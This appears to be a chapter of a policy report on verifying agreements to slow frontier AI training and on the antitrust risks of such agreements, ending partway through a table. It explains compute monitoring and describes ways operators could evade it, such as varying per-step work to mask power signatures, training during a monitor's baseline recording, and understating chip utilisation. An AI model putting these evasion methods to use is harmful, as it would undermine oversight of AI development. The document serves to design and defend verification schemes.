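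AI models run on specialised processors that very few firms can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes their supply chain. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at these companies would see nearly every new AI chip before its buyer did.

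### How much hardware a frontier run needs

Take a run of 10²⁷ operations, ten times the threshold in California's SB 53. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, or some 40 per cent of its theoretical peak. The run needs

10²⁷ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹² chip-seconds.

Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so finishing in that time takes about 320,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including each chip's share of the servers, network and cooling, they draw 450 megawatts, the output of a medium-sized power station.

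Chips of 2026 do more computation per watt. Nvidia's B200 has a peak of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and twice that with less precise 8-bit numbers. The table assumes that it also sustains 40 per cent of its peak and draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the building's other power use.

| Run finished in 90 days | H100, 16-bit | B200, 16-bit | B200, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
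| 10²⁷ operations | 320,000 chips, 450 MW | 143,000 chips, 286 MW | 71,000 chips, 143 MW |
| 10²⁶ operations | 32,000 chips, 45 MW | 14,000 chips, 29 MW | 7,000 chips, 14 MW |

The bottom row is more relevant because most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations. A 14-megawatt site is still large, but not rare. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which was probably an undercount.

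### Shavit's proposal of 2023

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a scheme that many later ones build on. Each chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would record at random moments a hash of whatever part of a model was in the chip's memory. A hash is a short code that changes if the data it was computed from changes, but doesn't reveal that data. The company would also keep a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, read the hashes and ask for the transcript that explained each one. The countries that produce chips would track them from the factory so that no company could keep a second, undeclared set.

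The sample can be surprisingly small. Suppose a share φ of a company's chips took part in a forbidden run, and each of those holds an incriminating record with probability q. The chance that s inspections all miss is (1 − φq)^s, so catching the run with probability p takes

s ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − φq).

If chips save a record every ten days on average and the run continues for 30 days past the limit, q is about 0.95. If a tenth of the chips took part, inspecting 24 chips gives a 90 per cent chance of catching the run. If only a hundredth took part, inspectors need to check 242 chips for the same chance. Monthly inspections on this scale could meet the three-month deadline for discovering a breach in the earlier repeated-game example.

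Shavit also estimated that, with ten million chips in the world, about 232 inspectors could catch any run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere. That is fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The world now has about 20 million frontier AI chips, which would roughly double the number of inspectors needed.

The proposal had weaknesses that nobody has fully fixed. Hundreds of thousands of chips already in use lacked the necessary security features. The firmware couldn't reliably distinguish AI training from climate modelling, so some chips would need exemptions. A chip maker could also conspire with a chip owner to ship firmware that secretly keeps no record.

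### Four claims to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into four claims that an inspector has to confirm: the company did the work it declared, that work obeyed the rules, its known chips did nothing else, and it has no hidden chips. A company that wants to cheat will exploit whichever claim inspectors check worst, so excellent evidence for three of them is worth little if the evidence for the fourth is weak.

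They found six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The last three need no new technology, though they work less well if a company shares its secret with only a few loyal people. The table covers the methods that rely on hardware and records.

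| Method | The company declares | Inspectors check | A match shows | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register, sales records | Number, type and location of chips | Factory output, invoices, serial numbers | It owns the chips it listed | Records cover most chips; no common register |
| Satellites, power data | Its sites and their capacity | Cooling equipment, electricity use | It probably has no large hidden site | Usable now, above about 10 MW |
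| Site inspection | Chip count and layout | Rooms and a random sample of chips | The chips are where it said | Long used for nuclear sites; needs a right of entry |
| Activity logs | Chip-hours for each kind of work | Totals against chips, power and network traffic | No large block of work is missing | Ordinary logs exist; secure ones do not |
| Partial re-running | Code, data and saved versions of a model | Random segments, computed again | The declared run probably took place | Research methods, unproven at frontier scale |
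| Mechanisms in chips | The software its chips may run | Records that the chip has signed | This chip ran this program | Early versions on sale, probably breakable |

### Finding every chip

The most complete rules for a register are in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would give each country 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into a declared facility. Each country would list these chips, with serial numbers where available, update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any of them. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory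 they couldn't monitor would have to stop making them.

The number 16 follows from the treaty's limits on training. The treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²². Sixteen H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. These limits are well below today's frontier because the treaty is meant to stop progress. A pacing agreement could register only clusters of several thousand chips or more, which would spare its inspectors most of the search.

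Existing sales records already link most frontier chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them, but has located the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total. They think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. A million H100s in one place could complete the 10²⁷ run in 29 days, but they would draw 1.4 gigawatts, which would be hard to hide. The realistic danger is therefore a set of smaller sites working together.

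Analysts searching satellite images for data centres look mainly for cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt data centre needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. A 1-megawatt data centre can use the same equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and a 100-kilowatt one fits in a 12-metre container. One image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten discuss found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. A site just under 10 megawatts, with 5,000 B200s working at 8-bit precision, could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over four months. Intelligence agencies may be able to see more than this, but a site would be harder to find if its owners deliberately hid it.

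Chips could also help report their location. If a chip answers a server's signal within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some means of locating exported AI chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that inspections are only one of several options in the version a House committee passed in March, and that the text calls them "periodic" without requiring them to be unannounced. An owner who knows the date of an inspection can move chips beforehand. The requirement Rehman quotes also applies only to chips sent to, or moved within, foreign countries, so it would not help check an American company's data centres at home.

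### Reading the power supply

Once inspectors have located the chips, they need to find out what the chips are being used for. In large training runs, thousands of chips compute in step and then exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular pattern. Inference, which means running a finished model, usually doesn't produce this pattern.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) built a detector that follows this rhythm and tested it on simulated power data. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, it caught at least 96 per cent of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with false alarms 1 per cent of the time. The only one of eight hiding methods that worked was to vary the amount of work in each step wildly. This hid the run in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but the detector still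 caught at least 87 per cent of these runs over a whole day. In small-scale training, the method also took 93 to 267 per cent more computing power to produce an equally good model. If that held for large runs, an operator who escaped detection would still advance at about half speed or less.

A sensor closer to the chip can detect more. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clipped a coil around a chip's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. A model fitted only to the permitted work flagged all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That is very good for one monitor, but if each of 100,000 chips had its own and the rate stayed the same, inspectors would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. They would have to ignore isolated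 alarms and look for alarms from many chips at once.

Kimpson also found a way to defeat the monitor without triggering any alarm. If the operator secretly trains a model while the monitor's baseline of normal work is being recorded, the monitor learns to classify training as normal. Inspectors should therefore record the baseline themselves, preferably on chips they control.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and proposes combining them with cloud companies' billing records and checks on who the customers are. Verifying that a building is powered down is far easier than verifying what a busy one is computing, so a complete pause is simpler to police than pacing, which lets the chips run but restricts what they do.

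### Making the accounts add up

Larsen and Dean's proposal to cap capabilities research depends on each company keeping a database of every job on its chips, with the hours it used, the type of chip, the user, the model and the kind of work. Auditors would compare the totals with the number of chips the company owns. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every other pacing rule needs such records too. For example, a company that has promised not to use its new model for research during a waiting period could break that promise on chips that nobody is monitoring.

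A company can hide computing work by understating how fast its chips run. If the chips sustain 40 per cent of their peak speed but the company declares 30 per cent, its declared jobs appear to fill the whole day while a quarter of the real work goes unreported. To detect this, inspectors need an independent estimate of how fast each job should run, which is hard to make for code that the company has spent years tuning.

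Larsen and Dean concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown that companies are determined to evade. They think auditors could hold the error to about 6 per cent with further measures. Six per cent of the capacity needed to perform 10²⁷ operations in 90 days could perform 6 × 10²⁵ in the same period, which is six times the legal threshold that Anthropic favours. If the 6 per cent refers to a company's total computing power, a company with a 15 per cent cap on capabilities research could use 21 per cent for that research.

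Network records could expose invented log entries, because a chip can't take part in a large job without exchanging data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a cluster without requiring both sides to trust the same processor. The recordings supply raw evidence for checking a company's declaration, but they can't reveal a cluster it never declared.

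### Running part of the training again

Inspectors could check that a declared run really happened by repeating a sample of it and seeing whether they get the same model, since repeating all of a frontier run would take as much computation as the original. For example, a company could divide its run into 10,000 segments and hand over hashes of the model at the start and end of each. Inspectors would then recompute 300 segments chosen at random, using 3 per cent of the run's computation. If the company faked 1 per cent of the segments, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. If it faked only one segment, the chance would be 3 per cent.

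The results won't match exactly, because large clusters add numbers in slightly different orders each time and the small rounding differences grow as training continues. *OVIG* (2026) therefore compares gradients, the corrections that training makes to a model, and accepts differences within a tolerance set by experiment. A company could try to hide small changes inside the tolerance. It might also invent a plausible history for a model it made in some other way, and Baker and colleagues say inspectors would need further tests to catch that.

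Re-running a declared job cannot reveal a second, undeclared run on other chips, even if the results match perfectly. It must be combined with compute accounting, which rules out other work if the declared jobs really used all the available chip-hours.

### Checks built into the chip

A chip could keep its own records. Some AI chips already have secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software, and Confidential Computing, which runs a program in a protected area and signs the result. With stronger versions of these features, a chip could certify which code and data produced a model. This would give inspectors the most direct evidence, since they would not have to infer what the chip did from power use or network traffic.

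The present versions are probably too easy to break. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in Intel's and AMD's versions in 2024, and low-budget researchers have repeatedly defeated large companies' protections. The owner of a data centre can also physically attack its chips, with no time limit. Faults in the silicon are usually permanent, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

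Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees avoid part of this problem by using a separate processor to monitor the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), written for the British government research agency ARIA, describes the idea. The second processor sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure and checks the chip's work against rules that the parties can update. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers versions built into new chips and others retrofitted to old ones. Monitoring all the traffic between chips would still require redesigning some of the most advanced networking hardware.

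Some designs would make a chip block forbidden work. Enforcement would be immediate, but whoever controlled the rules could also switch off a competitor's data centre. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. Scher and colleagues expect ideal on-chip mechanisms to take two to five years to develop, though weaker ones may be possible sooner. Until then, the treaty they propose relies on people with physical access to the chips.

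### Proof without giving away the model

The evidence that would convince an inspector is often what a rival would most want to steal. To re-run a segment of training, an inspector needs the training code, the data and the model itself. Anthropic's redactions showed how protective a company can be of much less than that, even with evaluators it had chosen.

A company can hand over the hash of a training transcript on the day it finishes a run and keep the transcript itself private. If a question arises a year later, inspectors can use the hash to confirm that the transcript they see is the original. The hash doesn't show that the original was accurate, so somebody still has to test that.

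In principle, a company could use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical technique for showing that a computation followed a rule without revealing anything else about it. The company could prove that it trained a model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations without disclosing the model or the data. In 2023 Shavit judged cryptographic proofs of this general kind far too inefficient for frontier training. Baker and colleagues rely mainly on secure hardware to keep the model and data secret.

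One of their designs is a small trusted cluster. The inspectors supply the computers and make sure they run correctly, while the company controls the room and everything that leaves it. The company loads its code and model, the computers run the agreed tests, and only a short answer comes out. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at 16-bit precision, so if each test releases at most a kilobyte, stealing the model would take about two billion tests. But a good algorithmic trick might fit into a single kilobyte, so the company would want the answer to be as close as possible to a plain pass or fail.

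Another dispute is over who may see the test. A company that knows the questions can prepare its model to pass, but one that doesn't may fear they are designed to extract its secrets. Confidential computing could keep the test hidden from the company while limiting what the test can report. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this kind of confidential safety evaluation with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. An agreement between rivals would put the method under much more strain than a pilot between cooperating organizations.

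### What the hardware can't show

Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. Scher and colleagues estimate that this requirement has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the electricity needed for the 450-megawatt run would fall below 10 megawatts, the least that satellites can reliably detect, in about three and a half years, even if chips never improved. If the run started on B200s at 8-bit precision, this would take less than two and a half years. AI that speeds up research would shorten both periods.

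Inspectors could try to slow this decline by looking for new methods as well as counting operations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests reviewing the training code on monitored clusters for techniques that could only have come from forbidden research. A violator might develop a method on a small secret cluster but would want to use it on the large, monitored ones. Inspectors would need a list of permitted techniques, the skill to recognise an unfamiliar one, and extensive access to the company's trade secrets.

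Reinforcement learning is a more immediate problem because the model's repeated attempts at each task are inference, and they can take up much of the computing power. A detector that distinguishes training from inference may therefore classify a large part of the run as permitted work. The parties could count the attempts towards a training limit, but would have to identify them from logs.

Research also resembles customer use. When an engineer at a frontier company asks a model to improve some training code, the chips do the same sort of work as when a customer asks it to fix a website. The requests differ in who made them and why. A company could let a friendly outside firm do the research through a customer account and buy back the results. Power meters won't detect this, though an embedded evaluator who can read the user records and talk to the engineers might.

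Hardware checks could detect a large secret training run and put an approximate ceiling on the research a company does. But they are poor at verifying that a company kept a particular model away from its researchers for 14 days, which is the one limit Anthropic has adopted.

### Who would build the checks

Nvidia would have to build or permit most mechanisms inside its chips, and it earns money by selling more chips. Cloud companies hold the billing records, but they may also own stakes in their largest AI customers. Google designs AI chips, rents them out, trains frontier models and owns part of Anthropic. If each supplier certified its own equipment, Google would vouch for itself at every stage and for one of its competitors.

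Suppliers also control much of the information about what is possible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's own people had told him privately they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. A government without its own chip engineers would have struggled to judge the trade group's claim.

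Independent testing would help. Baker and colleagues found that chip companies rarely invite leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and that even companies offering rewards for finding serious faults seldom pay more than $100,000. A hidden training run could be worth billions, so the parties to an agreement could jointly fund much larger prizes. They could also give the attackers real clusters to work on, and they should publish the rate of missed violations along with the rate of false alarms.

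Shared design would guard against hidden back doors in sensors. Each party would examine the same open plans, watch the sensors being made, and pick finished units at random to take apart. This is practical for a power meter or a network recorder, which can be simple. It is much harder for an AI chip with tens of billions of transistors, which is a good reason to begin with devices outside the chip, even though they collect less information.

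Rival companies would be good at testing each other's equipment, but someone outside the industry has to set the permitted error, because raising it from 6 to 10 per cent would loosen the limit for all the companies without any of them breaking it.

Few people are working on this so far. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes a small group of engineers developing the technology. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert who surveyed the field in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

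The draft treaty requires owners to switch off any group of chips whose activity inspectors can't establish, and to let the inspectors confirm that the chips stay off. Under this rule, a company loses money every day that the verification tools remain unfinished, so it has a strong reason to help complete them. A voluntary pacing agreement without the rule would give the company the opposite incentive, because chips that nobody could check would keep running.

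## When competition law forbids rivals to slow down together

Suppose the checks worked, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed an agreement to keep their models below a common limit. Such agreements between competitors have been legally suspect in the United States since Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890.

### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Act outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil cases, and the Justice Department can also prosecute individuals, who face up to ten years in prison. State attorneys general and customers can sue as well. A customer who wins collects three times the loss, and each company in the agreement is liable for the whole sum,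 including its rivals' share.

A company can't break section 1 by itself, because the offence is the agreement. But courts can find an agreement without a signature or even a meeting. In *Interstate Circuit*, decided in 1939, a cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight as addressees, and asked them to set a minimum ticket price for cinemas that showed their films later. The distributors largely went along. Nobody proved that they had spoken to each other, but the Supreme Court found an agreement because each had joined the plan knowing that it needed the others.

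Rivals may lawfully watch and copy each other, so a plaintiff who accuses them of making an agreement has to allege facts, beyond their similar behavior, that make one plausible. In *Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court threw the case out before any evidence-gathering because each company might have had its own reasons for staying in its territory.

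Plaintiffs therefore look for behaviour that would make no sense for a company acting alone. The July letter and Anthropic's June pledge both suggest that a frontier company would slow down only if its rivals did too. If several of them slowed down together, a plaintiff could quote the companies' own explanation of why none would have done it alone.

Inviting a rival to collude can draw a government complaint even if the rival never accepts. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, which published coupon inserts for newspapers, of inviting its only rival to collude. Its chief executive had explained on a public call with analysts how the two firms' price war might end. The FTC relied on a statute that is broader than the Sherman Act. Private customers can't sue under that statute, so this risk comes only from the government.

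### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Once a plaintiff has proved that an agreement exists, the court has two ways to judge it. Under the first, the per se rule, it condemns the agreement without asking what effects it had or why the companies made it. Courts reserve this rule for a few kinds of agreement that almost always hurt buyers: fixing prices, dividing markets and restricting output.

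Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs their effects on competition. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies must then show that it has a benefit to competition, such as a better product. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the benefit in a less restrictive way, or that the harm outweighs it.

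Restricting output normally means making less of something so that buyers will pay more for it. A limit on AI progress needn't reduce how many subscriptions a company sells, but frontier companies compete largely by improving their models, so improvement is much of what they produce. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) defines output restrictions to include agreements that limit a product's development or availability. Felstead, a policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks a coordinated pause fits that definition. If a court agreed, the companies would lose without getting to explain the danger they were trying to avoid.

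A court might not agree, because judges sometimes decline to use the per se rule for arrangements they have little experience of, and no court has ruled on a joint slowdown of AI. Judges also decline to use it when rivals can't offer the product at all without some common rules. The usual example is a sports league, where teams must agree how many players take the field. This exception fits AI poorly, since the companies already sell their models without such rules. Escaping the per se rule also doesn't guarantee a win. In 1984 the Supreme Court used the rule of reason to judge the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA)'s limits on televised football, and the NCAA lost.

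### The engineers who argued that competition was dangerous

The biggest obstacle to a safety defence is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, which prevented competitive bidding. The society argued that engineers who had to underbid each other would cut corners and endanger the public with badly designed buildings and bridges.

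The Supreme Court held that this argument was irrelevant even if true, calling it a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so a defendant can't justify restraining competition by arguing that it is harmful. An industry that believes it is an exception has to persuade Congress to exempt it.

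The Court reached this result under a shortened form of the rule of reason. So a frontier company that persuaded a court not to apply the per se rule could still find that the court would not count safety as a benefit. The ruling still held in 2021, when the NCAA asked for lenient treatment because its rules served educational as well as commercial aims, and all nine justices refused.

Some safety arguments do succeed under competition law, because customers often want safety. If rival companies agree on a standard test for whether a model leaks private data, a hospital choosing between models can compare them, which helps competition. A cap on capability is harder to defend this way, because its main benefit would go to people who aren't customers, and many customers would rather have the stronger model.

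One line of cases is slightly more favorable to the companies. The American Medical Association had told doctors not to work with chiropractors, and in 1983 a federal appeals court allowed it to defend the boycott as concern for patients. The association had to show that the concern was genuine, reasonable and its main motive, and that no less restrictive measure would have addressed it. It lost, partly because it could have tried educating the public. Frontier companies would also have to show that no less restrictive alternative would work. Their best argument is that a company can't slow down alone without letting a less careful one take the lead, but the companies' own brief pauses in autumn 2026 weaken that argument.

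Another possible distinction, Felstead suggests, is that the dangers of frontier AI are catastrophic and diffuse, and fall largely on people outside any transaction. A court might therefore look more favorably on a pause triggered by a failed test and monitored by outsiders. But a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired an engineer. That leaves only the difference in scale, and nothing in the 1978 decision's reasoning suggests that a large enough danger changes the rule.

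### Car makers who agreed not to clean up too fast

Competition authorities have also dealt with companies that used technical cooperation to slow an industry down. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed since 1953 not to compete in developing or installing pollution controls. In 1955 the companies had also agreed to share their patents on these devices free of charge, which looked public-spirited because each could then use what the others had invented.

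According to the government, the car makers agreed in 1961 to wait until the 1963 models before fitting cars sold outside California with a device that captured engine fumes, although they could have done so a year earlier. In 1964 they allegedly agreed to try to delay exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models, although it was feasible to install them on the 1966 models. The two sides settled in autumn 1969 with a consent decree, a court order that the defendants accept without a trial. The car makers admitted nothing. The decree forbade them to agree on delays and restricted their exchange of technical information. Because no court ruled on the allegations, the case is poor authority for what section 1 means, but it shows that the government was willing to treat a joint delay in technology as a conspiracy.

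The European Commission went further in 2021. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that "limit or control" technical development. A pacing agreement would fit that wording even more closely than it fits the American idea of restricting output.

The case concerned AdBlue, a liquid that diesel cars inject into their exhaust to break down harmful nitrogen oxides. Using more of it cleans the exhaust better but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014, engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met regularly and agreed on tank sizes and how far a car should travel between refills. The companies had the technology to clean exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. The Commission found that their agreement removed the uncertainty about whether any of them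 would use it.

The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission reduced the fines by 20 per cent because it had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development. It also told the companies which of their joint work was acceptable, including a standard shape for the AdBlue filler neck and common software for controlling the dose.

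Both groups of car makers allegedly cooperated to give the public less protection, whereas a pacing agreement is supposed to give it more. That difference matters morally, and perhaps to a prosecutor deciding whether to bring a case. But the Commission fined the car makers for removing uncertainty about what rivals would do, and honest companies in an assurance game need that uncertainty removed before they can slow down together.

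### The lawsuit of 18 September 2026

Six days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's company, which makes Grok. They filed the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini nationwide, and they ask for triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026), the complaint makes a single claim, under section 1.

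The complaint takes all its facts from executives' public statements and press reports, as Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Most cartel cases rely on leaked emails or an insider's confession. The plaintiffs say the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They identify the offer as Amodei's call for limits on progress that would let companies slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and the acceptances as Musk's "Dario is right", posted within about an hour, and the replies from Altman and Hassabis. Two days later Altman said progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

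Levine reports that the plaintiffs also allege some private contact, claiming that a working group of company representatives had been meeting regularly since July. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

They claim a harm they call a quality-adjusted overcharge. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month, and competition would have raised the usefulness of the service from 100 to 120 units, but the agreement holds it to 110. At the competitive rate of $20 for 120 units, 110 units are worth $18.33, so the subscriber overpays by $1.67 a month. For 10 million subscribers over a year, that comes to $200 million, or $600 million after tripling.

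The plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they also accept the companies' right to ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to the "shortcut" of replacing each company's accountability with collective restraint. They do not dismiss the danger either. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the most powerful companies control its safety.

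None of the companies had an immediate comment when the Associated Press asked the day after the filing. Altman had already given part of OpenAI's likely answer, saying the company did not need to wait for an exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence". The plaintiffs had served all four companies by 3 October. Their formal responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the first case conference is on 23 December. No court has yet ruled on the claims or allowed the plaintiffs to represent other subscribers.

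The plaintiffs' case is strongest on communication between the rivals, which is usually the weakest part of a cartel case. *Interstate Circuit* suggests that an open proposal to a whole industry, once accepted, can be an agreement. The plaintiffs don't allege that the companies' fears are fake, and under the engineers' case they don't need to. Lehane's statement may be the plaintiffs' most useful evidence, because it describes joint work rather than shared opinions. But it doesn't cover SpaceXAI, and Musk's three words are weak evidence that his company promised anything.

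It is much less clear what the companies agreed to do. Amodei's essay contained no number, date or penalty. Altman accepted only the first step, embedded evaluators, which a company can host without slowing down. The July letter asked the government for help, and the Supreme Court has long protected competitors from antitrust claims over joint lobbying, even when their motives are selfish.

According to Stan, the plaintiffs treat Amodei's remark that some safety conversations would need a government waiver as proof that the companies understood the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent. The first inference is unpersuasive, because someone who says that talks need permission has given some evidence that the deal doesn't exist yet. If courts accepted this inference, companies would also learn never to raise the question in public, which would make secret arrangements more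 likely.

The plaintiffs' case is also weak on harm. They concede that the alleged slowdown has not yet affected any product, because development takes months, and Anthropic then released a stronger model on 9 November. Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining may help them more, although Amodei presented it as the company's own choice. To win damages, they would also have to show how good the models would have become without the slowdown. That would be hard, because even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could measure the company's actual progress only roughly. An injunction to stop the slowdown would be easier to win, because it requires only a threatened loss.

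On the public record, the plaintiffs have a decent argument that the companies coordinated but a weak one that they agreed on a limit. The companies may well get the case dismissed under *Twombly*. If they don't, the plaintiffs can demand internal messages about pacing, and every conversation between the companies since July could become evidence.

### Felstead's analysis and the lawyers who worry less

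Felstead reached the problem before the lawsuit did. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, takes Alaga and Schuett's 2023 scheme, in which a model's failure on a danger test triggers a pause, and compares four ways of setting it up:

- **Each company decides for itself.** Public pressure may push companies to pause, but they promise each other nothing, so there is little antitrust risk.
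- **The companies sign a pausing agreement.** They commit to stop research and releases when any member's model fails. This risks condemnation per se.
- **Each company contracts separately with the same auditor.** The auditor tests every model and tells all the companies to pause if one fails. Objective tests and an independent auditor help, and Felstead thinks the companies could argue for the rule of reason. But one company's failure still stops another company's work.
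- **A law requires the pause.** Obeying it isn't a conspiracy, and the antitrust problem disappears.

OpenAI's charter shows how easily a company can move from slowing down on its own towards agreeing with a rival to slow down. In it, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building human-level general AI first, it will "stop competing with and start assisting" that rival. OpenAI could decide to stop by itself, but assisting would take the rival's consent, and Felstead thinks the combination might then count as an agreement to restrict output.

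His most troubling observation is that whatever makes a pause effective also makes it easier to attack in court. A pause needs commitments, notice of failures, verification and consequences for leaving, and each helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. The public argument between Pachocki and Kaplan over how to measure a common limit has the same drawback. Competitors may lawfully debate perplexity, but if they later adopt the same cap, their essays will look like early negotiations.

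Verification adds a risk because competitors who exchange sensitive information, such as release dates and prices, can end up coordinating without a formal agreement. Access to a rival's unreleased model could reveal just as much. Pass-or-fail reports from an inspector would reduce the risk from sharing information, but not the risk created by the promise to stay below a limit.

Felstead is much less worried about ordinary safety work. He thinks courts would probably uphold most joint testing and sharing of incident reports under the rule of reason, and that the fear of a lawsuit hinders this work more than the law itself does. A company's chief lawyer has to consider years of litigation even if the company would eventually win.

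Other lawyers are less worried. Evan Miller of the law firm V&E, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says the companies have more room for collective safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question to a group of antitrust experts, quoted anonymously in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption, and several thought existing law was adequate, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One wrote that the rule of reason "can handle the current need for legitimate cooperation", but also pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

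These views conflict with Felstead's less than they seem to. Miller is writing about safety work, and it is unclear whether a shared cap would count as "legitimate cooperation". None of the experts quoted by the Chamber names a case in which rivals successfully defended a joint limit on innovation. One, citing the engineers' case, doubted that agencies may weigh safety against competition, and feared that allowing it would lead companies to invoke every other social goal. The lawyers who think the risk is overstated are probably right about research and testing, but they have not yet shown that it is overstated for a slowdown.

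The companies also can't count on enforcers to be lenient. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Even if federal enforcers decided not to sue, states and private customers still could.

### Which kinds of cooperation are risky

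The table applies these distinctions to the forms of cooperation now being discussed in the United States. The rankings are judgements, since no court has ruled on any of these forms of cooperation in AI.

| Form of cooperation | What the rivals settle together | Likely test | Risk | What would change the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety research | Which methods and incident reports to exchange | Rule of reason | Low | Higher if they also exchange release dates, prices or training plans |
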